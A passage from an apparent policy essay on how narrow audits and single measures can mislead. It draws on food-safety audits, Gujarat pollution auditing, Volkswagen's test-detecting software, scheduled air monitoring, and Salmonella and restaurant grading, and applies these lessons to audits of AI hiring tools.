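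The calculation leaves out one benefit, which is that plants may fix their faults because an auditor is coming. A high pass rate would then be partly good news. But *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) gives another reason to expect many passes. Suppliers want the cheapest certification they can get, so an auditor who wants their business has an incentive to probe less and judge risks more leniently. This problem comes from the auditor's dependence on suppliers rather than from the audit's narrow scope, though each can make the other worse. A buyer that replaces its own check with an audit loses more when the audit is weak.

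The Association of Health Care Journalists notes that certain companies refused to rely on the auditing industry. Nestlé's decisions show that a large buyer can keep its own auditors even where third-party audits are common. Whether an audit displaces a buyer's own checks therefore depends on the buyer as well as the audit. Displacement is most likely where a firm could afford its own checks but no rule requires them.

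### What shoppers infer from a label

Most of the public never sees an audit report. Defending itself against the widow's lawsuit, Primus argued that nothing suggested her husband had read or relied on the audit. Shoppers instead see a claim on the packet or in an advertisement. The widow alleged that Frontera described its produce to retailers and the public as "Primus Certified".

Schuldt and Schwarz tested how people interpret claims like this in *The "Organic" Path to Obesity?* (2010). Some students read that Oreo cookies contained organic flour and sugar, and others read an ordinary description. The organic label certifies how farmers grow the ingredients and does not concern calories. Both groups saw the same calorie count on a nutrition label, but students who read the organic description judged the cookies to be lower in calories and thought people could eat them more often.

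A second experiment in the same article came closer to showing people become less vigilant. Students read about someone who was trying to lose weight and wanted to skip exercise after dinner. They were more forgiving if the person had chosen an organic dessert rather than a conventional one.

Schuldt, Muller and Schwarz found a similar pattern in *The "Fair Trade" Effect* (2012). Fair trade certification concerns how producers are paid and treated, yet people estimated that chocolate had fewer calories when it was described as fair trade. In another experiment, the researchers dropped the label and said the manufacturer treated its workers either well or badly. Good treatment lowered the calorie estimates of people with strong ethical views about food, but not everyone's.

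Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises a person's opinion on others. It would help explain why a buyer who sees "superior" does not ask about *Salmonella* tests, or why an employer might take a vendor's claim about its New York bias audit as a sign of general quality. The experiments have an advantage over the food cases because the researchers decided at random who saw the claim. But they measured beliefs about calories, not whether people looked for more information, and students judging a cookie have less at stake than professional buyers.

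To measure scrutiny directly, researchers could describe the same AI hiring tool to two groups of employers and tell only one group that it has a good impact ratio. They could then count how many employers in each group ask about security or accuracy.

### Do regulators and voters lose interest?

Officials could check less for the same reason as buyers, or because an audit gives them an excuse to spend a limited budget elsewhere. In the peanut case, there is no evidence that the FDA stayed away because of AIB's scores. The FDA had not inspected PCA since 2001, according to Consumers Union's *House focuses on industry's role in food safety* (2009), but Georgia's inspectors visited the plant on its behalf.

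The FDA may not even have known Jensen Farms' audit results. Powell and colleagues note that neither the auditor nor the audited company had to report bad results to a regulator, even an automatic failure. After the *Listeria* outbreak, the FDA investigated the farm without reviewing its recent audits. Private audits became more common as governments relied less on their own inspectors, but the shortage of inspectors may have come before the growth in audits.

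Better evidence on officials and voters comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. The researchers told them about voluntary programmes in which companies restrained their own behaviour, and asked about government regulation of the same industry. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

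These experiments meet the standard that the food cases miss, because they compare what people wanted with and without the programme. They also suggest that companies could have a motive to offer a small restraint now to avoid a larger one later. Whether the public loses depends on how well the voluntary programme works. A cheap programme that achieves most of what a law would have could leave everyone better off.

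The experiments differ from single-property audits in two ways. The companies acted voluntarily, whereas a mandated audit is a government rule, and its sponsors may want to extend it once they have an agency and a budget. The companies' programmes also addressed the same problem as the regulation they displaced. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz did not test whether action on one problem, such as bias, reduces demand for laws on another, such as security.

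The first of these differences is smaller for voluntary AI audits. Six of the largest AI companies accepted outside auditors under the White House accord, so it looks more like an industry-wide programme than a single company's pledge. If the environmental results carry over, this kind of agreement is the most likely to weaken demand for a binding law. At least some legislators are still interested in one, since the draft federal bill on licensed verification organisations would go well beyond the accord.

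### Audits that brought in more scrutiny

A narrow audit can also bring more attention to properties it did not examine. After the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis programs, researchers retested the same companies, tested others and went on to tasks the audit had not covered, such as guessing age.

Published figures had a similar effect in New York City, where researchers and then the State Comptroller's staff examined the hiring audits that employers had posted. The original audits did not have to be good to have this effect, because outsiders could read them and notice their faults.

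The food audits reached a much smaller audience until something went wrong, and then scrutiny increased. Kellogg required its suppliers to test their plants for contamination, and Vitamin Cottage began testing the peanut products it bought. After the Jensen Farms outbreak, many retailers started to test cantaloupes for *Listeria* and *Salmonella*, and Primus expected buyers to make auditors swab surfaces in the plants. These changes address the problem that a clean-looking building can still produce unsafe food, but the deaths prompted them, and a serious outbreak might have prompted them without any audit.

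The written audits did help people identify what had to change. Because Dilorio had recorded the untreated water, committee staff could ask why he took off no points, and this led them to Primus's policy of scoring only against regulations. *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012) reports that committee members then asked the FDA for new rules and guidance on auditing. The faults they listed included the audit's disregard of guidance and best practice. If Dilorio had left the water out of the report as well as the score, the flaw in the criteria would have been harder to find.

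Victims and their families also took the auditors to court. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Findings & Recommendation* (2014), a judge took a widow's allegations as true, as the law requires at that stage, and concluded that the food auditor Primus owed a duty of care to the people who ate the farm's food. It was enough that the farm and its distributor relied on the audit, even if the victim had never seen it. Several other courts agreed. In *Underwood v. Jensen Farms et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma first held that Primus owed consumers no duty, but later changed course and granted the plaintiff's request to reconsider.

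Lytton's article *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* examines negligence lawsuits as a way to discipline auditors paid by the firms they audit. Liability gives auditors a reason to take more care, but it could also lead them to promise narrower checks and state those limits in their contracts.

In New York, employers that published nothing escaped the Comptroller's review. When extra scrutiny falls mainly on firms that disclose an audit, other firms have one more reason not to publish.

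## How are single measures gamed, and is narrow scope to blame?

Narrow scope explains some gaming, but it was not the main problem in the best-measured case. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired auditors who routinely reported false pollution readings, even though the audits covered eight pollutants. The auditors became far more honest after a reform changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work, but left the list of pollutants the same. Narrow scope mattered more in two cases from the United States, where some counties had cleaner air on the days when monitors were running and Volkswagen sold diesel cars that were clean only in the laboratory.

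### Readings just under the limit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

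By 2009 regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants were paying, many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

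The researchers and the regulator tested a reform on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 of the plants at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
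- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings, as backchecks, at some of the plants under the old system. The results were clearest for particulates from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the backchecks put 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks.

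Results can bunch just under a threshold without anyone lying. Plants might spend just enough on pollution control to pass, or the government might have chosen a limit that most plants could barely meet. But the backchecks didn't bunch there, as they would have in either case.

The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors probably often measured nothing and wrote down a figure slightly below the limit, since an auditor who wanted only to flatter the client would not have made a clean plant look dirtier than it was. A figure just below the limit would satisfy the client and might attract less attention than a very low one.

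### The same auditors under new rules

Under the reform, the auditors' particulate figures moved much closer to the backchecks. The table gives the share of readings that lay between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Some false reporting evidently continued, since 39% is far more than 14%. Across all eight pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reform reduced such reports by about 80%.

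Better auditors do not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and those firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

Plants running their filters properly only for the audit cannot explain much of the gap between the reports and the backchecks. It could explain some of the gap, because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a college would repeat the reading, and they may have neglected their filters after the auditor left. But plants under the new rules also knew the date of the audit, and most of the false reports about them disappeared.

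About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

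The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's response to violations helps to explain why, because an honest audit put mainly the worst polluters at risk of serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% when they found more than ten times the limit.

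The estimated average also depends on the plants with extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because these plants had histories of violations, which suggests that the readings were real.

Nobody knows for certain which part of the reform mattered most. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and they may not work alone. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor may risk a bad backcheck to keep a reputation for leniency. Some evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonuses began. However, every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so some other change that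 year might explain the jump.

### Why a longer list did not keep auditors honest

The Gujarat audits were broad compared with New York's hiring audits. Auditors had to report five measures of water pollution and three air pollutants, describe the production process and the plant's pollution controls, and recommend improvements. Despite this breadth, false reports were common for both air and water under the old system, and an auditor willing to invent one reading could invent all eight with little extra effort.

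The reform left this list unchanged. The case shows that auditors can produce worthless figures even when they have many properties to check, and that changing their incentives can make the figures much better without adding properties to the list. Under the old incentives, adding a ninth pollutant would probably have produced another invented number.

However, the experiment did not compare long lists with short ones, so it does not show whether a narrower audit would have led to more lying or less. The researchers also did not measure pollutants outside the list. A plant could have reduced the eight that auditors checked while releasing more of something else, as some American plants did when they cleaned their exhaust gas and put the waste in rivers.

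Some plants avoided the audit altogether. Only about 70% submitted a report in the first year, although the regulator could close plants that didn't. Some plants claimed to be exempt, much as employers in New York decided that the hiring law did not cover them. The reform did not clearly change how many plants submitted reports, and the researchers found signs that particularly dirty plants had stayed away under the old system.

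### How Chinese cities won over their monitors

Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks statewide in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. It is unclear how that clause fits with random assignment.

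Duflo and colleagues studied the reform for only two years and warned that its effects might fade, for example if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a similar problem that has since appeared at the stations that measure city air in China.

City governments in China originally ran the air quality monitoring stations, and the readings affected their leaders' careers. Some officials cheated by spraying water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid.

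The cities could not hire or fire their monitors, but they could still give them other work. After the change, cities were 16.6 percentage points more likely to have awarded a separate contract to their own monitor, up from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements did not change. Officials also took less action against air pollution by firms within 15 kilometres of a station.

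Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform in the cities that signed these contracts. The estimate is rough because satellites measure air quality less precisely than ground stations and the cities chose when to award the contracts. But it suggests that a regulator needs to look at all the business between an auditor and a client, not just the audit. India's new rules address this by barring auditors from auditing any company with which they have another contract.

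### Cleaner air every sixth day

The auditors in Gujarat reported false figures. A measure can also mislead when every reading is accurate, if the readings come from unusual days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found an example in US particulate monitoring under the Clean Air Act.

Many monitoring sites run only one day in six to save money. In 1993 the EPA put the annual cost of such a site at about $21,000, compared with $41,000 for one that runs every day. The EPA publishes the dates before the year begins, so anyone can find out when the monitors will run.

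Zou used satellite measurements to compare pollution around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. On average, the air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when the county's particulate level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

A gap of this size could decide whether a county passes. The limit for fine particles in those years was an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county has 14.9 on monitored days and 15.9 on the other five days of each cycle, a gap of about 7%. The monitor records 14.9, and the county passes. The true average is

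(14.9 + 5 × 15.9) / 6 ≈ 15.7,

which is over the limit. Few counties are likely to have kept this up all the time, since the large gaps appeared mainly when a county risked failing.

A drop in pollution every sixth day is hard to explain innocently. Weekly habits would not produce it, because the monitored day moves through the week. Zou found no such drop around monitors that ran daily, and the drop disappeared where monitoring sites shut down. It was also absent around monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured hazardous air pollutants with no legal limit. People seem to have responded to the schedule only when a bad reading could have consequences for them.

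Local governments probably contributed, since they face penalties when a county fails and know when a monitor has recorded bad air. They can also issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that such warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. They can explain only some of the gap, because the schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

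Factories may have helped too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can move production to another day more easily than a power station can. Zou has no direct evidence that these manufacturers moved production.

After a monitoring site shut down, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and changed little on the others, so the gaming had not made the air worse on unmonitored days. Residents had been getting slightly cleaner air one day in six, but the gaming could also let a county escape the stricter rules that would have cleaned its air on the other five.

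Here the narrow scope is to blame, because the monitors ran on too few days. Measuring ten more pollutants on the same dates would not have closed the gap. At sites that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou found signs of gaming at the ones far from a daily monitor. A secret random schedule might also work, but technicians have to collect and analyse the filters by hand, and local officials who knew the dates could pass them on.

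Gaps in the record can also be suspicious. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed such behaviour. The problem there may be lack of independence as much as narrow sampling, because the authority that would suffer from a bad reading may also control the monitor.

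### Clean in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a laboratory emissions test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had installed software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act in September 2015, nearly seven years after the deception began.

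Much the same thing had happened in the 1990s with heavy truck engines. Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* how manufacturers programmed the engines to meet the limits at the speeds and loads used in the test. After some time on the open road, the engines switched to settings that saved fuel but increased pollution. The trucks released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers denied installing illegal devices but settled with the EPA for $83 million.

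Coglianese and Nash blame a weakness in performance-based regulation, in which the government specifies a result and lets companies decide how to achieve it. This freedom can make compliance much cheaper, but it also lets companies design their products around the test, so the rule can be only as good as the test. Their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), recommends that regulators keep looking for such tactics after a rule takes effect. Abandoning performance standards would sacrifice real savings, and companies can evade other kinds of rules too.

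The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts how the cheating was discovered after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. Repeating the official laboratory test would not have exposed it, because the software would have detected the procedure again and the result would have been the same. Backchecks worked in Gujarat because the auditors there had misreported what the instruments would show. Volkswagen's laboratory readings were accurate, but the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory.

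The test failed because it covered too few driving conditions. Measuring more pollutants in the laboratory would have made little difference, because the car could run its full emissions controls for the whole session. A road test of nitrogen oxides alone would have revealed the fraud.

### Harm without cheating

Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) separates fraud from two other problems. In "teaching to the test", a firm meets the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In "tunnel vision", regulators set a standard for one goal and firms meet it at the expense of another.

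American rules on child-resistant packaging are a good example of tunnel vision. Regulators required medicines and dangerous household products to come in containers that children could not easily open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults couldn't open the containers either. Some adults who managed to open an aspirin bottle then left it open, which made it easier for a child to swallow the tablets. Regulators took years to write a standard that required containers to be hard for children to open but manageable for adults.

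Air bags had a similar history. The first official test used crash dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed air bags to inflate with enough force for a body that size. These air bags protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

In both cases an honest and independent auditor would have passed the product. The manufacturers had not lied or disguised anything, and a repeat test would have confirmed their results. The remedy was to broaden the tests to cover another property of the bottles and more kinds of people for the air bags. Coglianese does not estimate how often this happens, and these are famous failures among many product standards. But they show that narrow criteria can do harm even when everyone follows the rules.

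### What invites gaming?

A firm that knows the threshold knows exactly how much it needs to improve. In Gujarat, a particulate reading of 149 met the limit and one of 151 broke it, so a plant that only wanted a compliant report did not need a reading much below 149. Without a threshold, there would be less reason for figures to bunch, though a firm might still want the best number it could get. New York's hiring law has no pass mark, but lawyers and employers know that a ratio below 0.8 can cause trouble. With enough published audits, a researcher could look for a cluster of ratios just above 0.8, but the result would be hard to interpret because employers may have kept lower ratios private.

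A firm that knows when it will be audited can behave well for just that day. Staff at the Peanut Corporation of America cleaned its Georgia plant before the auditor's annual visit, and some American counties seem to have cut air pollution every sixth day, when it was monitored. This is easiest when a firm can change its behaviour cheaply, as a factory with spare capacity can. Installing a better filter takes longer, but the plant may then have little reason to remove it.

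A fixed procedure allows a firm to prepare for the conditions of the test. Lam and colleagues want precise criteria partly so that results from different auditors are comparable, but companies can also study a procedure that is precise enough for every auditor to repeat. AI developers and vendors can likewise fit a system, or the report about it, to a test they know in advance.

A client who picks the auditor may not have to prepare for the test. Industrial plants in Gujarat could shop for a lenient auditor and pay less for a report without real measurements than for a proper one. Shopping for a lenient auditor works equally well whether the audit is narrow or broad.

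Adding properties to an audit can discourage gaming, but only if a firm has to game each of them separately. Suppose that each false figure has a 10% chance of being caught, independently of the others. A firm with one false figure is caught 10% of the time. With eight, the chance that at least one is caught rises to

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

If a single trick works on all eight, the chance may stay close to 10%. The situation in Gujarat was closer to this, since a plant with a compliant auditor didn't need to worry about individual pollutants. Volkswagen's software similarly worked for the whole laboratory test, however many exhaust gases technicians measured.

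## When does one measurement reveal wider problems?

One measurement can reveal wider problems if those problems share a cause with what it measures and nobody can easily improve the number without removing that cause. Few measurements meet both conditions for long. Tests for *E. coli* detect sewage in water well, but in 1993 hundreds of thousands of people in the Milwaukee area fell ill from tap water that met national standards. Among AI models, a good score for one kind of safety is usually weak evidence of safety of another kind.

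The strongest case for a narrow audit involves a careless firm. Suppose the vendor of the retail chain's hiring tool keeps messy records, with duplicate applications and applicants listed under the wrong names. This poor record-keeping could lower the women's impact ratio, make the tool worse at picking good workers and leave copies of interviews on unprotected servers. An auditor who calculated only the ratio would find it low, and anyone who investigated why would soon find the other two faults.

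### How much a pass is worth

Researchers usually express the strength of a link between two properties as a correlation, *r*. It is 1 if the properties rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they show no such tendency, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose the properties are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the link between them. A system that is *x* standard deviations above the mean on the first property will then be, on average, *r*·*x* standard deviations above the mean on the second.

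The top half of a bell curve averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. Systems in the top half on the first property therefore average 0.8*r* above the mean on the second:

| Correlation | Average on the second property (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of being in the top half on the second property |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 67% |
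| 0.7 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 86% |

With a correlation of 0.3, a pass is only slightly better than a coin toss as a guide to the second property.

A very bad result is more informative. Even a weak proxy can be quite good for deciding where to look first, though it is nearly useless as reassurance. Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools, the correlation between a good impact ratio and good security is 0.3, and officials can test the security of only 50 tools. If they choose 50 at random, they will find on average 2.5 of the 50 least secure tools. If they choose the 50 with the worst impact ratios, they will find about 7. But the other 43 are among the 950 untested tools, so a buyer who picks one of those 950 still has a 4.5% chance of getting one of the 50 least secure, compared with 5% before the audit.

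Gaming makes the proxy weaker. Suppose each vendor's reported score is its true score plus whatever it gains by gaming, and the gaming has nothing to do with security. If the gains vary between vendors as much as the true scores do, the correlation falls from *r* to

*r* / √(1 + 1) = 0.3 / 1.41 ≈ 0.21.

If every vendor's score rose by the same amount, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, though more vendors would clear a fixed pass mark. The worst case is when the vendors that neglect security are also the most eager to game the ratio. The correlation could then become negative, meaning that vendors with better scores would tend to have worse security.

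Honest work can also make one measurement a poor guide to others. Microsoft's face-analysis program became almost equally accurate for all groups at guessing sex, which auditors had tested, but not at guessing age.

### *E. coli* and the Milwaukee outbreak

Public health officials have deliberately used proxies for more than a century. Sewage can carry dozens of dangerous viruses, bacteria and parasites. Each needs its own test, some tests are slow or expensive, and a small sample may miss a germ even when there is enough of it to make people ill. *E. coli* is much easier to find because it lives in the intestines of people and other warm-blooded animals, leaves the body in enormous numbers, and grows readily in a laboratory. Most strains are harmless, but finding it in water indicates contamination by faeces, which may have carried other germs too. Food inspectors use the same reasoning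 when they test carcasses for *E. coli*, since careless slaughter can spill gut contents onto the meat.

American water rules in the early 1990s used several such signs. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, utilities had to test for coliforms, the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. They also had to disinfect water from rivers and lakes and usually filter it. To judge whether treatment was adequate, the government used human gut viruses and a parasite called *Giardia*, but not another parasite, *Cryptosporidium*.

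In the spring of 1993, *Cryptosporidium* passed through the filters of one of Milwaukee's two treatment plants. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) estimates from a telephone survey that 403,000 people had watery diarrhoea as a result. Investigators found the parasite in ice that people had made from tap water at the time. At least 50 people died, according to the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks*.

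Chlorine probably explains why the coliform test gave no warning. It kills *E. coli* easily, but *Cryptosporidium* has a tough shell and survives. In an untreated river, the two may well arrive together from the same sewage or farmyard. Once a plant has chlorinated the water, a clean coliform test shows that the chlorine worked on bacteria, but the parasite may still be alive. Laboratories in Milwaukee found no increase in other gut infections during the outbreak, which fits this explanation. Although everybody involved was trying to make the water safe, the treatment had much the same effect as gaming the test, because it removed the warning sign without removing the parasite.

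The water at the southern plant did become much cloudier from 23 March until the city closed the plant on 9 April. But cloudy water had occurred before without any known illness, according to Healio's *Cryptosporidium in Milwaukees water supply caused widespread illness* (2012), and the treated water still met national standards. The city had been measuring cloudiness more often than the law required, but this did not help much because nobody knew what a high reading meant. The decisive clue came when the director of the city laboratory saw *Cryptosporidium* in a patient's stool sample.

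Testing for *E. coli* is still worthwhile despite what happened in Milwaukee, because it is a cheap way to catch sewage that has got past the disinfectant or entered the pipes afterwards. In Milwaukee, the test failed as evidence for the much broader claim that the water contained nothing harmful.

### Cleaner chickens, but as many sick people

*Salmonella* on raw chicken is a more direct proxy because the bacterium causes illness, but infections have not clearly fallen as contamination has declined.

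In 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects American meat, set a limit for *Salmonella* on chicken carcasses. A plant failed if more than 12 samples in a set of 51 tested positive. Ollinger and Bovay, in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, cite an estimate that the new rules prevented 190,000 chicken-related illnesses a year by 2000. But the share of positive samples then rose from 9% in 2000 to 14% in 2005.

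The standard gave plants little reason to improve. FSIS had set the limit so that a plant with typical contamination would pass 80% of the time, and the agency would tighten it only if contamination fell. Plants that wanted to keep the limit lenient therefore had an incentive not to beat it. The consequences of failing were also limited, because a federal court ruled in 2001 that the agency could not shut a plant down for bad *Salmonella* results.

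FSIS then turned to publicity. In 2006 it sorted plants into three categories, the best for those with no more than 6 positive samples out of 51. It warned that it would probably publish results unless 90% of plants reached that category. In 2008 it began naming the plants that had not reached it. By 2010 only 5% of samples were positive.

Ollinger and Bovay analysed results from 185 plants to find out how much of this fall followed each step. After allowing for other influences, they found that the share of positive samples dropped by 6 to 10 percentage points after the 2006 announcement, and by another 3 to 5 points once FSIS started naming plants. The threat may have had a larger effect than the publication, which is plausible because a plant that expected exposure would want to improve before being named. But the study had no proper control group, since FSIS inspects nearly every plant,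 and the agency also changed its categories and its level of supervision when it made the threat.

FSIS reported in 2024 that *Salmonella* contamination of chickens had been decreasing without an observed reduction in illness in people, and estimated that chicken still caused 125,000 *Salmonella* infections a year, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA proposes new policy to reduce salmonella in raw poultry products* (2024). FSIS also acknowledged in its proposal for new rules that the country had missed its 2010 and 2020 targets for reducing *Salmonella* infections from all sources.

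One likely reason is that the standard measures only whether a sample contains any *Salmonella*, not how much or which type. Some types are far more likely than others to make people ill. Suppose 14 of 100 carcasses carry *Salmonella*, 5 of them with dangerous types and 9 with milder ones. A plant that eliminates *Salmonella* from only those 9 will cut its rate from 14% to 5% but prevent little serious illness. Advocates of sustainable farming warned in August 2026 that the types most likely to cause illness and death were increasing in American poultry, according to SEJ's *More Dangerous, Drug-Resistant Salmonella Rising In US Poultry* (2026).

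The poultry industry has a different explanation. In *NCC Says FSIS’s New Salmonella Framework Lacks Data, Research*, the National Chicken Council points out that other foods caused 89% of the *Salmonella* illnesses in outbreaks that investigators solved between 2017 and 2019. If most infections come from other sources, cleaner chicken might barely change the national total. The Council has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and most infections never become part of a solved outbreak. Still, the national total is an imprecise way to judge a rule about poultry, and both explanations could be partly right.

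FSIS's 2024 proposal would have made the test more closely tied to the risk of illness. It would have banned the sale of raw chicken and ground turkey that had both at least 10 *Salmonella* bacteria (strictly, colony-forming units) per gram and any detectable amount of a listed dangerous type, according to the announcement reproduced by Penn State Food Safety (2024). FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025 (FSIS, 2025) and said in its *Special Alert* (2025) that it would consider whether to update the existing standards.

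Those standards still apply, and FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) shows that the agency was still posting each plant's category in June 2026. Later that month, it announced a voluntary pilot in which plants can measure the quantity of *Salmonella* at several stages of processing or add a proven step to control it. Participating plants may ask to sample carcasses less often, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). In *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, the food-safety lawyer Bill Marler criticizes the pilot, writing, "This one measures. It does not decide." He describes the pilot accurately, but FSIS would need better measurements before it could set a defensible limit on quantity.

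### Do restaurant grades track illness?

Restaurant inspection combines dozens of observations into one score or letter. Researchers can test whether restaurants with better scores are less likely to make people ill and, separately, whether displaying the scores reduces illness.

The evidence for the first claim is poor. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004), a large Tennessee study, found that restaurants with and without outbreaks had the same average score. Two of its other findings suggest why. None of the 12 violations that inspectors cited most often was a critical food safety hazard. And some inspectors gave an average score of 69 while others gave 92, so a restaurant's score could depend heavily on who visited. A score made up largely of minor faults and differences between inspectors would correlate weakly with illness even if no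 restaurant tried to game it.

For years, the evidence for the second claim came mainly from Los Angeles County, which introduced restaurant grade cards in January 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Their article became a standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading.

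Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% figure and then showed why it was unreliable. The original data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records back to 1983 and saw that one of the largest *Salmonella* outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Investigators traced much of it to eggs from a single large ranch. By 1998, infections were already falling in both Los Angeles and neighbouring counties. That year the *Salmonella* rate dropped from 20.0 to 16.1 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles. It fell further, from 20.3 to 12.0, in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

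Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. They found an "effect" of about the same size.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is statistically insignificant, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Restaurant chains might plausibly raise their standards across a region, but the egg outbreak is the better explanation because infections began to fall years before the first card appeared, and fell faster in Orange County.

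The grades may still have affected health. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and according to a summary by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, sounder study designs cannot reliably detect even a substantial effect in such erratic data. They also did not dispute the findings about inspection scores and customers, so the grades may have affected both.

The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, compared the city with the rest of the state before and after it introduced letter grades. From 2011 to 2015, *Salmonella* infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. As with the original Los Angeles study, anything else that changed only in the city could have caused the difference. If the grades did help, they probably did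 so by making restaurants more careful in general, which would not make an individual restaurant's grade a reliable guide to its risk.

### Do AI safety scores go together?

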